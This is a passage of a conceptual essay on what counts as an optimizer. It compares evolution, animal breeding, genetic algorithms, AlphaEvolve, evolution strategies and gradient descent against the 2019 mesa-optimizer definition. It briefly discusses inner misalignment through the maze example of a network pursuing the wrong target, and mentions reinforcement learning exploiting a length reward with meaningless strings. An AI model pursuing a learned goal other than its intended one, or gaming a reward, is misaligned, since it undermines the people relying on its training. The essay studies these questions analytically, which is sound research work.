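Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a version that sometimes accepts a worse network. If a mutation raises the loss by Δ, the program keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ), where the programmer chooses β. On average, this version follows ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

The proof requires a smooth loss that depends only on the parameters, and it is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero. It also describes the average of many separate runs that start from the same network, rather than any single run. Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 parameters, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network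 as gradient descent. The match broke down when they used larger mutations. In a test of the version that sometimes accepts worse networks, single runs barely resembled gradient descent, although their average still resembled it.

Whitelam and colleagues say that the match doesn't extend to more complicated schemes, such as those that change a network's structure. But *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extends it to a parent with any number of offspring, where the program keeps the best offspring unless the parent is better. The program only has to identify the network with the lowest loss, not measure how much lower it is. More offspring help, but not in proportion to the number tested. The best of 100 mutations moves about six times as far down the gradient as a single attempt does on average.

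The sideways movements cancel out in the average path, but they slow each run because they tend to raise the loss on a curved surface. Whitelam estimates the slowdown relative to gradient descent as 2π times the sum of the curvatures in all directions, divided by the largest curvature. If a loss has 1,000 equally curved directions, mutation is several thousand times slower. If the curvatures fall off quickly, in proportion to 1, 1/2^1.3, 1/3^1.3 and so on, the estimated slowdown never exceeds a factor of about 25, however many parameters there are. Measurements on neural networks suggest that their curvatures fall off roughly this way, sometimes more slowly. Whitelam calls this a plausible scaling argument, not a proof for real networks, whose losses can also curve downwards in some directions.

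The two processes also behave differently near the best network. When *w* is within about one typical mutation of 3, many mutations in the right direction overshoot, and the program rejects those that end up further from 3 than before. The slope at the current point then no longer reliably predicts whether a mutation will help.

Gradient descent and the mutation program can behave completely differently if the loss isn't smooth. *gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* gives the example of a network with two identical parts that produces useless output whenever the parts differ. In a small version, the model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. It multiplies x by their average if they are equal and outputs 0 if they differ. On the data point x = 2, y = 6, the loss starts at 8. Almost any random mutation makes *a* and *b* different, which raises the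 loss to 18, so the mutation program rejects it and stays at 1 practically forever. The loss has no defined slope where *a* and *b* are equal, but differentiation software follows only the branch of the code that ran, so it gives both parameters the same gradient, −4. Both move to 1.4, then keep moving together towards 3.

Even when their paths match, the mutation program and SGD compute their steps differently. At every step, the mutation program tests a rival network by comparing its loss with the current network's. SGD instead calculates the slope of the loss, without testing a rival. Someone who thinks a search must evaluate rival candidates would therefore call the mutation program an optimizer but not SGD, even though the two produce the same networks on average. Hubinger and colleagues' principle allows this, because under it, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its algorithm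 and not on its results.

For the same reason, the match can't show that natural selection represents an objective. A population also produces random variants and keeps some of them, and if conditions are stable it may well move roughly uphill in fitness. But in Whitelam's programs, a loss function gives every network a number and another line of code compares the numbers to determine which network to keep, and the proof assumes both.

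## Do breeding and simulated evolution represent their criterion?

In breeding, as in natural evolution, animals vary, their offspring resemble them, and some leave more offspring than others. But in breeding, a person decides which ones do, and modern breeders often use a formula to decide.

### The selection index

The best-known formula is the Smith-Hazel index, a weighted sum of an animal's or plant's measured traits. Lin (1978) traces it to 1936, when Smith adapted a method Ronald Fisher had designed for telling species apart and used it to choose between plant lines. In 1943 Hazel extended it to animals, defining an animal's overall merit as the sum of its genetic values for each trait, weighted by how much money each trait is worth.

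*The Linear Phenotypic Selection Index Theory*, a guide to the method, points out that nobody can observe this merit, because measurements mix the effects of genes and surroundings. A ram may be heavy because it has good genes or because it ate well. The breeder therefore needs a prediction. If *g* stands for the genetic values, *w* for their economic values and *y* for the measurements, then

merit *H* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …

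index *I* = *b*₁*y*₁ + *b*₂*y*₂ + …

According to *Smith-Hazel Linear Phenotypic Selection Index*, a page of software documentation, the weights *b* maximize the index's correlation with merit. When the traits are unrelated, each weight is the trait's economic value times its heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genes.

Suppose an extra kilogram of wool is worth $6 and has a heritability of 0.5, while an extra kilogram of body weight is worth $2 and has a heritability of 0.2. Multiplying value by heritability gives weights of 3 and 0.4. Ram A grows 1 kg more wool than average but weighs 1 kg less, so it scores 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Ram B grows an average amount of wool and weighs 5 kg more than average, so it scores 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. Ram B is worth $10 more than an average ram and ram A is worth $4 more, but the breeder keeps ram A because more of its advantage is likely to be genetic.

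If the price of wool halves, the weight for wool drops to 1.5, ram A scores only 1.1, and the breeder keeps ram B. The sheep, the measurements and the way sheep inherit wool stay the same. Only the criterion changes, as when someone switches a route planner from minutes to kilometres, so the breeder's scoring rule is a very clear case of an explicitly represented criterion.

The index can penalize a trait that the breeder doesn't care about. An example for the breeding simulator AlphaSimR, on the software documentation site Quantargo, computes the weights for two traits and keeps the best two of ten simulated individuals. Both traits have a heritability of 0.5, and genes that raise one tend to lower the other (a correlation of −0.5). If the traits are equally valuable, both weights are one third. If the second trait is worth nothing, the weights are about 0.47 and −0.13, because a high value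 for the second trait is a sign of worse genes for the first. The breeder's records then contain both an objective (the economic values) and a somewhat different rule for choosing parents (the index weights).

### Endpoints and standards

A breeder usually has some idea of the animal they want to produce. A 2024 proposal would add a "no teleology" condition to definitions of natural selection, to exclude selection guided by an endpoint in an agent's mind. Under this condition, a farmer who spends ten years breeding for finer wool would not be carrying out natural selection, even though the flock meets all of Lewontin's conditions.

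Most people would probably accept that result. But the condition also excludes many of the clearest cases of a represented criterion, so adopting it makes "natural selection doesn't represent its criterion" partly true by definition.

Requiring an explicitly represented objective doesn't exclude every breeder who lacks a goal for the breed, because a standard for judging candidates is different from an endpoint. Darwin described people who kept and bred from their best dogs without any wish to change the breed, and called this unconscious selection. Such an owner knows what a good dog is like but has no picture of what the breed should become.

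Animals that choose their mates are in much the same position. Darwin thought that males compete for mates by fighting each other and by attracting females. A stag that drives away a rival can mate without any animal having judged which of them was better, but when a female chooses, she selects a male according to her preference.

In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson experimented on long-tailed widowbirds, African birds whose males grow tails about half a metre long. He cut some males' tails short and glued the cut feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more nesting females than those with short or ordinary tails. Andersson had changed only the tails, so the females must have been responding to them. This means that the females' nervous systems contain something like a rule for scoring males.

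A female's rule for choosing a mate is not the same as fitness. Females preferred males with glued-on feathers, even though the feathers didn't improve the genes those males could pass to their chicks. A male's success also depends on more than female preference, since a hawk may catch him before he mates.

It is less clear whether the preference is *explicitly* represented. The female cricket's body guides her to a singing male without storing a description of him, and a widowbird's preference might also be distributed across her brain. Even if a distinct group of nerve cells holds the preference, nothing represents the criterion that determines which preferences become more common. Females with one preference leave more descendants than females with another, just as moths of one colour outlasted moths of another.

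### Screening microbes

Biologists also breed microbes, for example to break down plastic or make useful molecules. Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In one, biologists set up the environment so that the trait they want helps the microbes grow. For example, a device called a morbidostat monitors bacteria and adjusts the dose of an antibiotic so that more resistant ones always have an advantage. The device has a rule for setting the dose, but it doesn't score any bacterium. In the other method, called screening, biologists measure the microbes and choose which to continue with.

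Screeners usually keep the single best population or the top tenth. Computer scientists have invented many other rules for choosing parents, and Lalejini and colleagues compared some of them in a simulation that used small self-copying programs in place of microbes. Each run had 96 populations, the number of samples on a standard laboratory plate, with up to 1,000 programs in each. The programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for space for about 25 to 35 generations. The simulation then counted how many programs in each population had performed each of 18 calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, and used the counts to pick parents for the next 96 populations. Lalejini and colleagues did 50 runs for each rule, with 2,000 of these cycles in each run.

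The most successful rule was lexicase selection. To choose each parent, it puts the calculations in a random order, keeps only the populations that score best on the first one, and uses the next to break ties. If population X scores 9 and 0 on two calculations, Y scores 0 and 9, and Z scores 6 and 6, a rule that adds up the scores always picks Z. Lexicase picks X or Y, depending on which calculation comes first, so it preserves specialists.

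Lexicase covered the most calculations, both in the best single population and across all 96, although the differences between the best populations weren't always large. It also gives candidates no overall score, since the same candidate can win one draw and lose the next, so it is unclear whether its rule is an objective function. The system does represent the rule, because every step is in the code.

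The calculations didn't benefit the programs that performed them, and they took time away from copying. The screening therefore favoured populations that calculated, while competition inside each population favoured programs that didn't. No population ever performed all 18 calculations. In a second experiment, each calculation also sped up the program that performed it. The 96 populations then covered more calculations between them when no winners were picked than when the best one or the top tenth was kept, probably because those two rules made the populations too similar. Lexicase still covered the most, with all 18 in 30 of its 50 runs, but its best single populations did worse than those of the other screening rules.

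The model had no complex ecology, so real microbes may behave differently. But breeders also face this conflict. Their written criterion is added to the unwritten one that an animal must reproduce, so an infertile ram leaves no lambs even if its selection index is excellent.

### Programs with and without a fitness function

In a genetic algorithm, a written criterion can be the only basis for selection. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *Selecting for Selection*, give an example in which each candidate is a string of 16 ones and zeros. Its fitness is twice the number of ones, so the highest possible fitness is 32. The program starts with 50 random strings. In each generation it copies every string, giving each digit a 5% chance of being reset at random to 0 or 1, and compares the copy with a randomly chosen member of the population. If the copy's fitness is at least as high, the copy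 replaces that member.

After 2,000 generations, the average fitness was 32. When Frans and colleagues made the program compare random numbers instead of fitness, the average was 16.1, about what random strings would have. If a programmer replaced "ones" with "zeros" in the fitness function, the same procedure would produce strings of zeros.

A genetic algorithm can also select for something other than its fitness function. Frans and colleagues tried selecting for novelty, meaning how much a string differs from its five nearest neighbours, and the average fitness ended at 15.8. In their own method, a small neural network takes each string's fitness, novelty, age and a few other measurements and returns the score that determines which string stays. The best networks generally gave higher scores to novel strings early on and to fit ones later. This algorithm has a written fitness function,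 but the criterion for survival is in the network's parameters, where it is about as hard to read as a reward model's.

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system with no fitness function. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes it as a population of programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory, with memory as their material and processor time as their energy. Copying errors produce variants, and programs that copy themselves well become common. Some of the evolved programs were parasites that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. Ray considered it essential that the system find its own fitness.

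Tierra's code does contain a rule about which programs die. When memory is nearly full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs from a queue, mostly oldest first, and programs that make errors move up the queue. A defender of the 2019 paper could call this a represented criterion. However, the rule gives no credit for copying, and a program that avoids the reaper for a long time but leaves no copies still disappears in the end. The reaper acts like a predator or a disease, except that a programmer can edit it.

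*Computational Life* (2024) reports experiments that began with random programs that couldn't copy themselves, in an environment "lacking any explicit fitness landscape". Self-copying programs tended to appear anyway. Selection for copying can therefore begin in a computer without anyone writing a fitness function or even the first self-copying program.

### The Avida experiment

Avida, a later system, combines features of Tierra and a genetic algorithm. Its programs copy themselves, but they run faster if they perform logic functions that the experimenter has listed. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how complicated abilities evolve. (This is the same Lenski who keeps the twelve populations of *E. coli*.)

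Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself and do nothing else. Whenever a program divided, its offspring replaced either a neighbour or the parent. The list had nine functions. Each of the two easiest doubled a program's supply of computing time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. An output with even one wrong digit earned nothing. The rewards were multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions got 2^25 (about 34 million) times the basic supply.

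With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible ways, and 124 of 360 populations (34%) evolved EQU, a difference that could be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

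The reward for EQU was the same in all these experiments, but the last group had no reward for simpler functions. Where those functions were rewarded, evolution reused their instructions to build EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, yet EQU disappeared when the experimenters reversed it.

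Avida represents only part of its selection criterion. A program's fitness is its total reward multiplied by its copying efficiency, which is the length of its genome divided by the energy it uses during its life cycle. The rewards are in a table that the experimenters edited, but the table has no entry for copying efficiency. A program that wastes fewer steps simply fills more of the grid, as it would in Tierra. Unlike a genetic algorithm, which compares candidates by their scores, Avida never uses rewards to compare two programs. A reward makes a program run faster, so it overwrites its neighbours more often.

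### Language models in the loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve replaces random mutation with code changes generated by language models. The user supplies a starting program and a function called "evaluate", which gives each candidate one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system prompts a language model with some earlier programs and their scores to generate a modified program, then runs and scores the result. It stores promising programs in a database and uses them in later prompts. If the aim is to find large graphs with a certain property, for example, the function checks for the property and returns the size of the graph.

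AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the system's evaluator its "fitness function". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, notes that the system cannot modify the evaluator.

AlphaEvolve's variation isn't blind in Campbell's sense, because the language model's prompt shows which earlier attempts did well and usually describes the problem. The criterion is therefore represented both in the function that scores programs and in the prompt that guides new ones. If a prompt asked for short programs but the function measured only speed, a long, fast program would win. For qualities that are hard to write into a function, such as simplicity, AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade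 programs, but that part of the criterion is then no easier to read than a human rater's taste. Novikov and colleagues say that because the system needs automatic scoring, it can't take on tasks that require manual experiments.

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, use random variation but handle the results unusually. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the program makes 30 versions of the model by adding small random numbers, called noise, to all its parameters. A reward function scores each version. The program subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation to get a standardized score *Z*, and then sets

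new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (*Z* × noise),

where α controls the step size. Suppose there is one parameter and only two versions, with noise of +1 and −0.5 and scores of 3 and 1. The average score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so *Z* is +1 for the first version and −1 for the second. The average of *Z* × noise is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the parameter rises by 0.75α.

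The program keeps neither version. It blends the candidates that pass into a new, untested model instead of retaining them. Orr said that blending would halt natural selection by using up the variation. An evolution strategy avoids this because the program adds fresh noise at every step.

Qiu and colleagues tested the evolution strategy on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It raised one 3-billion-parameter model from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning was 32.5%. The evolution strategy did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models, but they tested only one kind of puzzle, and the comparison comes from the method's developers.

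In another test, the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the question asks for a primary colour and the shortest correct answer is "Red", any three characters get full marks. With this same reward, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but the evolution strategy didn't. The represented criterion alone therefore doesn't determine what a search will find.

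Later work has reduced the computation the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version that uses a simpler kind of noise, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) tested a refinement of it in fourteen settings, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. None of this requires a gradient. According to *DART-ES* (2026), the training needs only a way to generate answers, a numerical reward, and changes to the parameters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses this to train models on how their answer to a question relates to their answer to a separate question about it, which ordinary gradient methods can't easily do. Almost any criterion can be used, as long as something turns it into a number.

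### From Tierra to a genetic algorithm

| Case | Does anything test candidates? | Is a criterion represented? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peppered moths | Yes, birds hunt them | No | Nowhere |
| Mate choice | Yes, the chooser responds to them | Yes, but it isn't fitness, and it may not be explicit | The chooser's nervous system |
| Breeding with an index | Yes, the breeder measures them | Yes | The economic values and index weights |
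| Screening microbes | Yes, biologists measure them | Yes, but competition within populations has its own criterion | The scoring rule |
| Tierra | Yes, they compete for memory and processor time | Not for copying, though there is a rule for deleting programs | The reaper's code |
| Avida | Yes, they compete for space and computing time | Partly | The reward table, which omits copying efficiency |
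| Genetic algorithm | Yes, the program scores them | Yes | The fitness function, or a network that replaces it |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, the evaluator runs them | Yes | The "evaluate" function, and usually the prompt |
| Evolution strategies | Yes, but the program blends them | Yes | The reward function |

Tierra and a genetic algorithm both make imperfect copies of existing variants and have room for only some of them. Both can lose a useful variant by chance, and neither has to predict which mutations will help. If Tierra searches, it does so in much the same way as the genetic algorithm.

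A genetic algorithm differs from Tierra in that it contains a rule that scores candidates, and its main program does the copying. The second difference makes the first useful. A Tierran program has to copy itself to persist, so anything else it does matters only if it affects copying. In the genetic algorithm, a string of 16 digits can't copy itself, and the main program copies whichever strings score well. The programmer can therefore reward ones, zeros or anything else, including the wrong thing by mistake.

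A programmer could try to write down Tierra's criterion by running each program alone for a fixed time, counting its copies, and keeping the programs that made the most. This would be a genetic algorithm with an explicit objective, and it would favour many of the same programs as Tierra. But it would give every parasite a score of zero, because a parasite alone in memory has no neighbour whose instructions it can use. To score parasites, the programmer would have to run them among other programs and choose which ones to include, whereas in Tierra a parasite runs among whatever programs are in memory at the time.

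## Why require an explicit objective, and can the requirement be reworded?

Requiring an explicit objective excludes Tierra and natural selection. It also makes a training program's status as an optimizer depend on whether the programmer wrote out the loss or only the update derived from it. The first argument for keeping the requirement despite this is that defining optimizers by what they achieve causes problems.

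### Bottle caps and livers

Before the 2019 paper, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan worried that people might write programs containing optimizers without realising it. Someone might train a network to get high rewards and end up with one that runs its own search, using a measure that has only correlated with reward so far. Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code, because one reason to identify an optimizer is to avoid running it.

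A natural first definition ignores the source code and counts a system as optimizing a function if the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system were missing or did something random. One of Filan's two counterexamples is a bottle cap. Far more water stays in the bottle with the cap on than without it, so by this definition the cap optimizes for keeping water in, even though it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

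A defender might reply that we should call something an optimizer only if that is the simplest way to describe it, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. Filan's other counterexample, a person's liver, avoids this reply because a liver is complicated and hard to describe. Without it, its owner would soon stop earning money, and if the rest of the body stays as it is, a liver could do little more to raise the owner's bank balance. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes the bank balance, because the money is a side effect of breaking down toxins and making proteins.

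One reader suggested that such things are instead downstream of an optimizer, since a designer made the cap and evolution made the liver. Filan answered that, by the same test, the Earth's crust would be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* requires an optimizing system to move from many different starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. This excludes the bottle cap, which does nothing to bring back spilled water. But *a new definition of optimizer* points out that an unattended toaster would qualify, because the bread ends up toasted or burnt however anyone rearranges it.

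Definitions based on behaviour also leave the observer free to choose the function, which is how even a brick can get a perfect score. The same trick works for a trained network. Call the network M, and let

F(x) = 1 if x is exactly M, and 0 otherwise.

M is the best possible network according to F, even if training failed and M gets every answer wrong. This is true but useless, because nobody can write F down without already having M, so F can't help anyone predict what training will produce. Requiring the objective to be explicitly represented in the training program excludes F, because no part of that program contains M until training finishes.

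### Why Hubinger wanted to look inside

In 2021 Evan Hubinger discussed the paper with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. One of his examples was a network that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and is then given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. One such network might still go to the exit, while another might go to the arrow. Nobody could have told the two apart by watching them during training, because both did the same thing.

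Both networks also earned the same reward, so the reward can't explain why training produced one and not the other. Hubinger thinks the training's inductive biases explain it, meaning its tendency to find some kinds of network rather than others that perform equally well. To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, researchers therefore need to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. Hubinger expects search to be fairly common because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules and still work in unfamiliar situations. Once a network searches, the criterion it uses has a large influence on what it does.

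These are good reasons to examine the inside of a network, but they don't clearly support the word "explicitly", because they require only that some criterion guide the search. When Hubinger summarizes the definition in the interview, he mentions search "according to some objective" but not explicit representation.

Filan tested the idea with a badly written maze program. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, which suggests that the program should look for long paths. But its variable "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of what "my_utility" specifies. He went by how the program uses "my_utility" and ignored the variable names. That seems right, but it means that no single variable holds the objective, and someone has to work it out from the two together.

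Hubinger agreed that a thermostat is probably an example of something that appears to pursue an objective without representing one internally, but he called it "a little bit of an edge case" because it is so simple. He counted humans as mesa-optimizers, though not as a central example.

None of this is a new definition, and Hubinger has kept using "mesa-optimizer" for systems that carry out a search. But one of his co-authors said in a forum discussion that he was happy to drop the claim that the systems to worry about are optimizers, as long as people keep the distinction between a system's own goals and the criterion that selected it. *Two senses of “optimizer”*, by another co-author, Joar Skalse, distinguishes systems that solve a mathematical problem, such as a computer running gradient descent, from systems that reliably push their surroundings in some direction, such as people. The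 first kind normally has a written objective function, but much of the worry about AI concerns the second.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system which searches has enough structure to pursue a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The maze example gives a reason to doubt that search is necessary. A network with the simple rule "move towards anything green" would also go to the arrow in the larger mazes, without comparing routes or representing a score.

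### The exchange between Fowler and Byrnes

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, an essay by Fowler, concludes that evolution doesn't meet the 2019 definition because it isn't a separate system, has no explicit objective, and can go in cycles. Fowler advises being much more careful about using evolution as an analogy for advanced AI.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a difference between two things matters only if it undermines the point someone was making by comparing them. Evolution started billions of years before machine learning and can't run on graphics chips, but nobody thinks those differences spoil the analogy. Byrnes thought Fowler's three differences were just as irrelevant to the arguments people make with the analogy.

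Byrnes addressed the complaint that evolution isn't a separate system by saying that some optimization processes have a system in charge of them and others don't. *Optimizer*, a wiki page, takes a similar view and suggests a way to find the part responsible, if there is one. If optimization happens in one state of a system but not in another that differs in only one region, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. For a robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley wherever the ground is too flat for the ball to roll, this test might pick out the robot. For the peppered moths it picks out too much, since selection for colour would stop if someone removed either the birds or the differences in colour.

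Byrnes's main objection was to requiring an explicit objective. Byrnes imagined two ways of training a language model to minimize perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In one, a program trains the model with the objective written out in Python. In the other, some clever hardware makes exactly the same changes to the model's parameters without representing or calculating the objective. Byrnes saw no reason to care about the difference, because the same process would unfold "with the same results, for the same reason".

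Fowler called this a great reply and became much less confident in the essay's arguments. But Fowler also said the essay was meant to question the definition, not to refute anyone's argument about AI. Fowler's point was that if evolution fails the definition, the definition may not pick out a natural category. It may sort processes by a feature that has little to do with anything else we want to know about them. Byrnes's argument arguably supports this, since it describes two training processes that are alike in every way he thinks important, though only one meets the definition.

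AlphaZero did more to change Fowler's mind. Its self-play has a shifting target too, yet any reasonable definition of optimization has to include it. The only difference from evolution that Fowler could still find was that someone can edit the conditions for checkmate. By the end, Fowler no longer thought evolution was meaningfully distinct from everything else people call an optimizer, and was fairly confident that the definition's requirement of an explicit representation needed changing.

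One of Fowler's objections was a guess that the clever hardware would be wildly inefficient, like a gigantic table of stored answers that replaces a search. Byrnes said this wasn't what he meant, but stored answers do show that his argument needs an extra condition. Suppose someone records every change that a training run makes to a network's parameters, then replays the recording on an identical untrained network. The replay makes the same updates and produces the same network. But if someone corrects a wrong label in the data, the training program will make different updates, while the replay will repeat the old ones. For Byrnes's argument to work, the two processes must make the same updates for any data and any starting point, not only in a single run.

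With that condition added, Byrnes seems to be right about the results of training. A much smaller example makes it easier to judge whether a written objective matters in other ways.

### Newton's iteration

Byrnes's example was a single line of Python. It takes a number x and a guess y, and replaces y with

y × (1.5 − xy²/2).

If x is 4 and y starts at 0.4, then xy²/2 is 0.32, and the new y is 0.4 × 1.18 = 0.472. Running the line again gives about 0.498, and a third run gives about 0.49998. The guesses approach 1/√x, which is 0.5.

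The line comes from Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function f equals zero. The method draws the tangent to the function's curve at the current guess and moves to the point where the tangent reaches zero. This means replacing y with y − f(y)/f′(y), where f′ is the slope. The function 1/y² − x is zero when y = 1/√x, and its slope is −2/y³, so the new guess is

y + (1/y² − x) × y³/2 = y + y/2 − xy³/2 = y × (1.5 − xy²/2).

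Byrnes describes the repeated line as an optimization algorithm that minimizes |x − 1/y²|, although the code doesn't contain this function or calculate its value. Byrnes also vaguely remembered a similar formula from reinforcement learning, where someone starts from a sensible objective and derives an update that never mentions it. The program that learned to press one of two buttons is an example, since it never computed its expected reward.

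But functions other than |x − 1/y²| also fit the code. The version of Newton's method for minimizing a function, which divides the slope by the rate at which the slope changes, gives exactly the same line of code when applied to xy + 1/y. So does ordinary gradient descent on xy⁴/8 − y²/4 with a step size of 1. For positive guesses and x = 4, all three functions are lowest at 0.5, but they don't all rank other guesses the same way. By Byrnes's function, 0.65 is a better guess than 0.4 (1.63 against 2.25, where lower is better). By xy + 1/y, 0.4 is slightly better (4.10 against 4.14). The code determines where the guesses end up if the first is between 0 and about 0.86, but it doesn't determine how good any other guess is.

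A written objective does determine this, and it is also easier to change. Replacing the squared error with the absolute error changed SGD's target from the mean to the median and left the rest of the program alone. Replacing 1.5 with 1.6 in Newton's iteration also changes the target, but it slows the convergence too. With x = 4, the guesses now settle at about 0.548 instead of 0.5. In the original version, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step once the guess is close, while in the edited version each step only reduces the remaining error to about a fifth of its previous size. The same number affects both the target and the method of reaching it, so changing the target this way also changes the method.

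An explicit objective therefore matters to anyone who wants to read or change what a process aims at, but it doesn't affect what the process does if nobody intervenes. Byrnes's point was about what a process does when left alone, as are most arguments that compare evolution with training.

### Four wordings

Byrnes later guessed that the 2019 paper requires an explicit objective to exclude trivial functions like F. He thought a slightly more general requirement would also exclude them: people should be able to work out the objective fairly easily by inspecting how the process operates, without having to simulate the whole process.

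This gives four ways to define an optimizer:

- **Literal:** the system searches for candidates that score high on an objective function that a distinct part of the system represents.
- **Causal:** the system produces candidates, and a consistent criterion causes it to keep some and lose others, whether or not anything represents that criterion.
- **Inspection:** the system searches, and people can work out its objective from its mechanism without simulating the whole process.
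- **Behavioural:** some function reaches much higher values than it would without the system.

The table applies these wordings to six cases. As before, a series of small improving steps counts as a search. The lookup table in the third row stores the best move for every position in noughts and crosses.

| Case | Literal | Causal | Inspection | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Yes |
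| Thermostat | No, though its dial stores a target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | Yes |
| Newton's iteration | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SGD | Yes, if the program contains the loss | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The behavioural wording can be applied without looking inside a system, which is useful for brains and for networks that no one understands. But it counts all six cases as optimizers, along with livers and toasters. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a forum user asks whether there is an accepted threshold between an optimizer and something merely described as one, or whether the difference depends on the observer. The reply is that this is still an open research question, but that, roughly, a thing is more optimizer-like the more reliably it reaches a target from different starting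 points and past different obstacles. Treating the difference as a matter of degree helps with the bottle cap, which would score very low, but not with the maze networks, because both reach the exit equally reliably in training.

Under the literal wording, SGD qualifies and natural selection doesn't, because only SGD has a written criterion, its loss. The causal wording reverses this result, because only natural selection rejects candidates. If the causal wording were loosened so that a criterion only had to influence which candidate comes next, SGD would qualify, but so would Newton's iteration and the thermostat.

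The causal wording excludes genetic drift and the surf that sorts sand. But it includes anything that people or machines copy with occasional changes, if some versions are copied more because of what they are like. Chain letters would qualify, since people may copy a letter more often if it contains a threat of bad luck. People who want a general theory of selection may be glad to include chain letters, but the wording is little help in finding out whether a network has goals of its own.

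Byrnes's wording seems the best of the four for comparing training processes. It treats a program with a written loss the same as one with only the derived update, and Newton's iteration satisfies it. The guesses stop changing when y × (1.5 − xy²/2) equals y, and a line of algebra shows, without running the code, that apart from y = 0 this happens only when xy² = 1. The lookup table fails because someone would have to work through the games that follow each stored move to discover that the moves are good. F also fails, because finding M means running the training.

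The wording depends heavily on its other condition, that the system searches. Someone who inspected a bottle cap's thread and seal could easily work out that it keeps water in, so the cap fails only because it doesn't try or adjust anything. A thermostat passes because it adjusts the heating and its dial shows the target temperature. A ball rolling into a valley also passes, if rolling counts as a series of small improvements. These results may be acceptable. *Selection vs Control* says that the 2019 paper's choice to leave out control processes "isn't obviously right". But anyone who wants to leave thermostats out will need a stricter account of search, because a rule about how easy an objective is to find won't exclude them.

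"Fairly easily" also depends on who is looking. A mathematician may recognize Newton's method at a glance, while most people would see an arbitrary formula. The problem is more serious for neural networks, which motivated the 2019 definition. Researchers can rarely read a network's objective from its parameters, so on a strict reading of Byrnes's wording, almost no network would count as an optimizer today, and some might become optimizers when someone invents a better tool for examining them. The literal wording avoids this problem because part of a network could represent an objective that nobody has found yet. Byrnes's wording could be relaxed so that the objective only has to follow from the mechanism in principle, but then it is no longer clear why the lookup table doesn't qualify.

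Natural selection partly passes the inspection test. Anyone who understands inheritance can work out, without running a simulation, that variants which leave more descendants than their rivals will tend to spread. But this rule doesn't give each variant a fixed score. When a variant's fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing, as in the hawk-dove game, a biologist may have to simulate successive generations to learn what selection will favour later.

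The word "fitness" can also bring back the trivial function. Calling moths the fittest only because they survived is much like giving a brick full marks for being a brick. A biologist can instead find a criterion in the mechanism by examining the bark and the birds' eyesight, then predicting that pale moths will do better before seeing which ones survive, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

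## Should evolution be called a base optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate base objectives and mesa-objectives outside machine learning. They write that evolution, to a first approximation, selects organisms by the objective function of inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers. But people don't usually care how common their gene variants are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we can think of evolution as a base optimizer and of brains as mesa-optimizers, whose behaviour isn't necessarily aligned with evolution.

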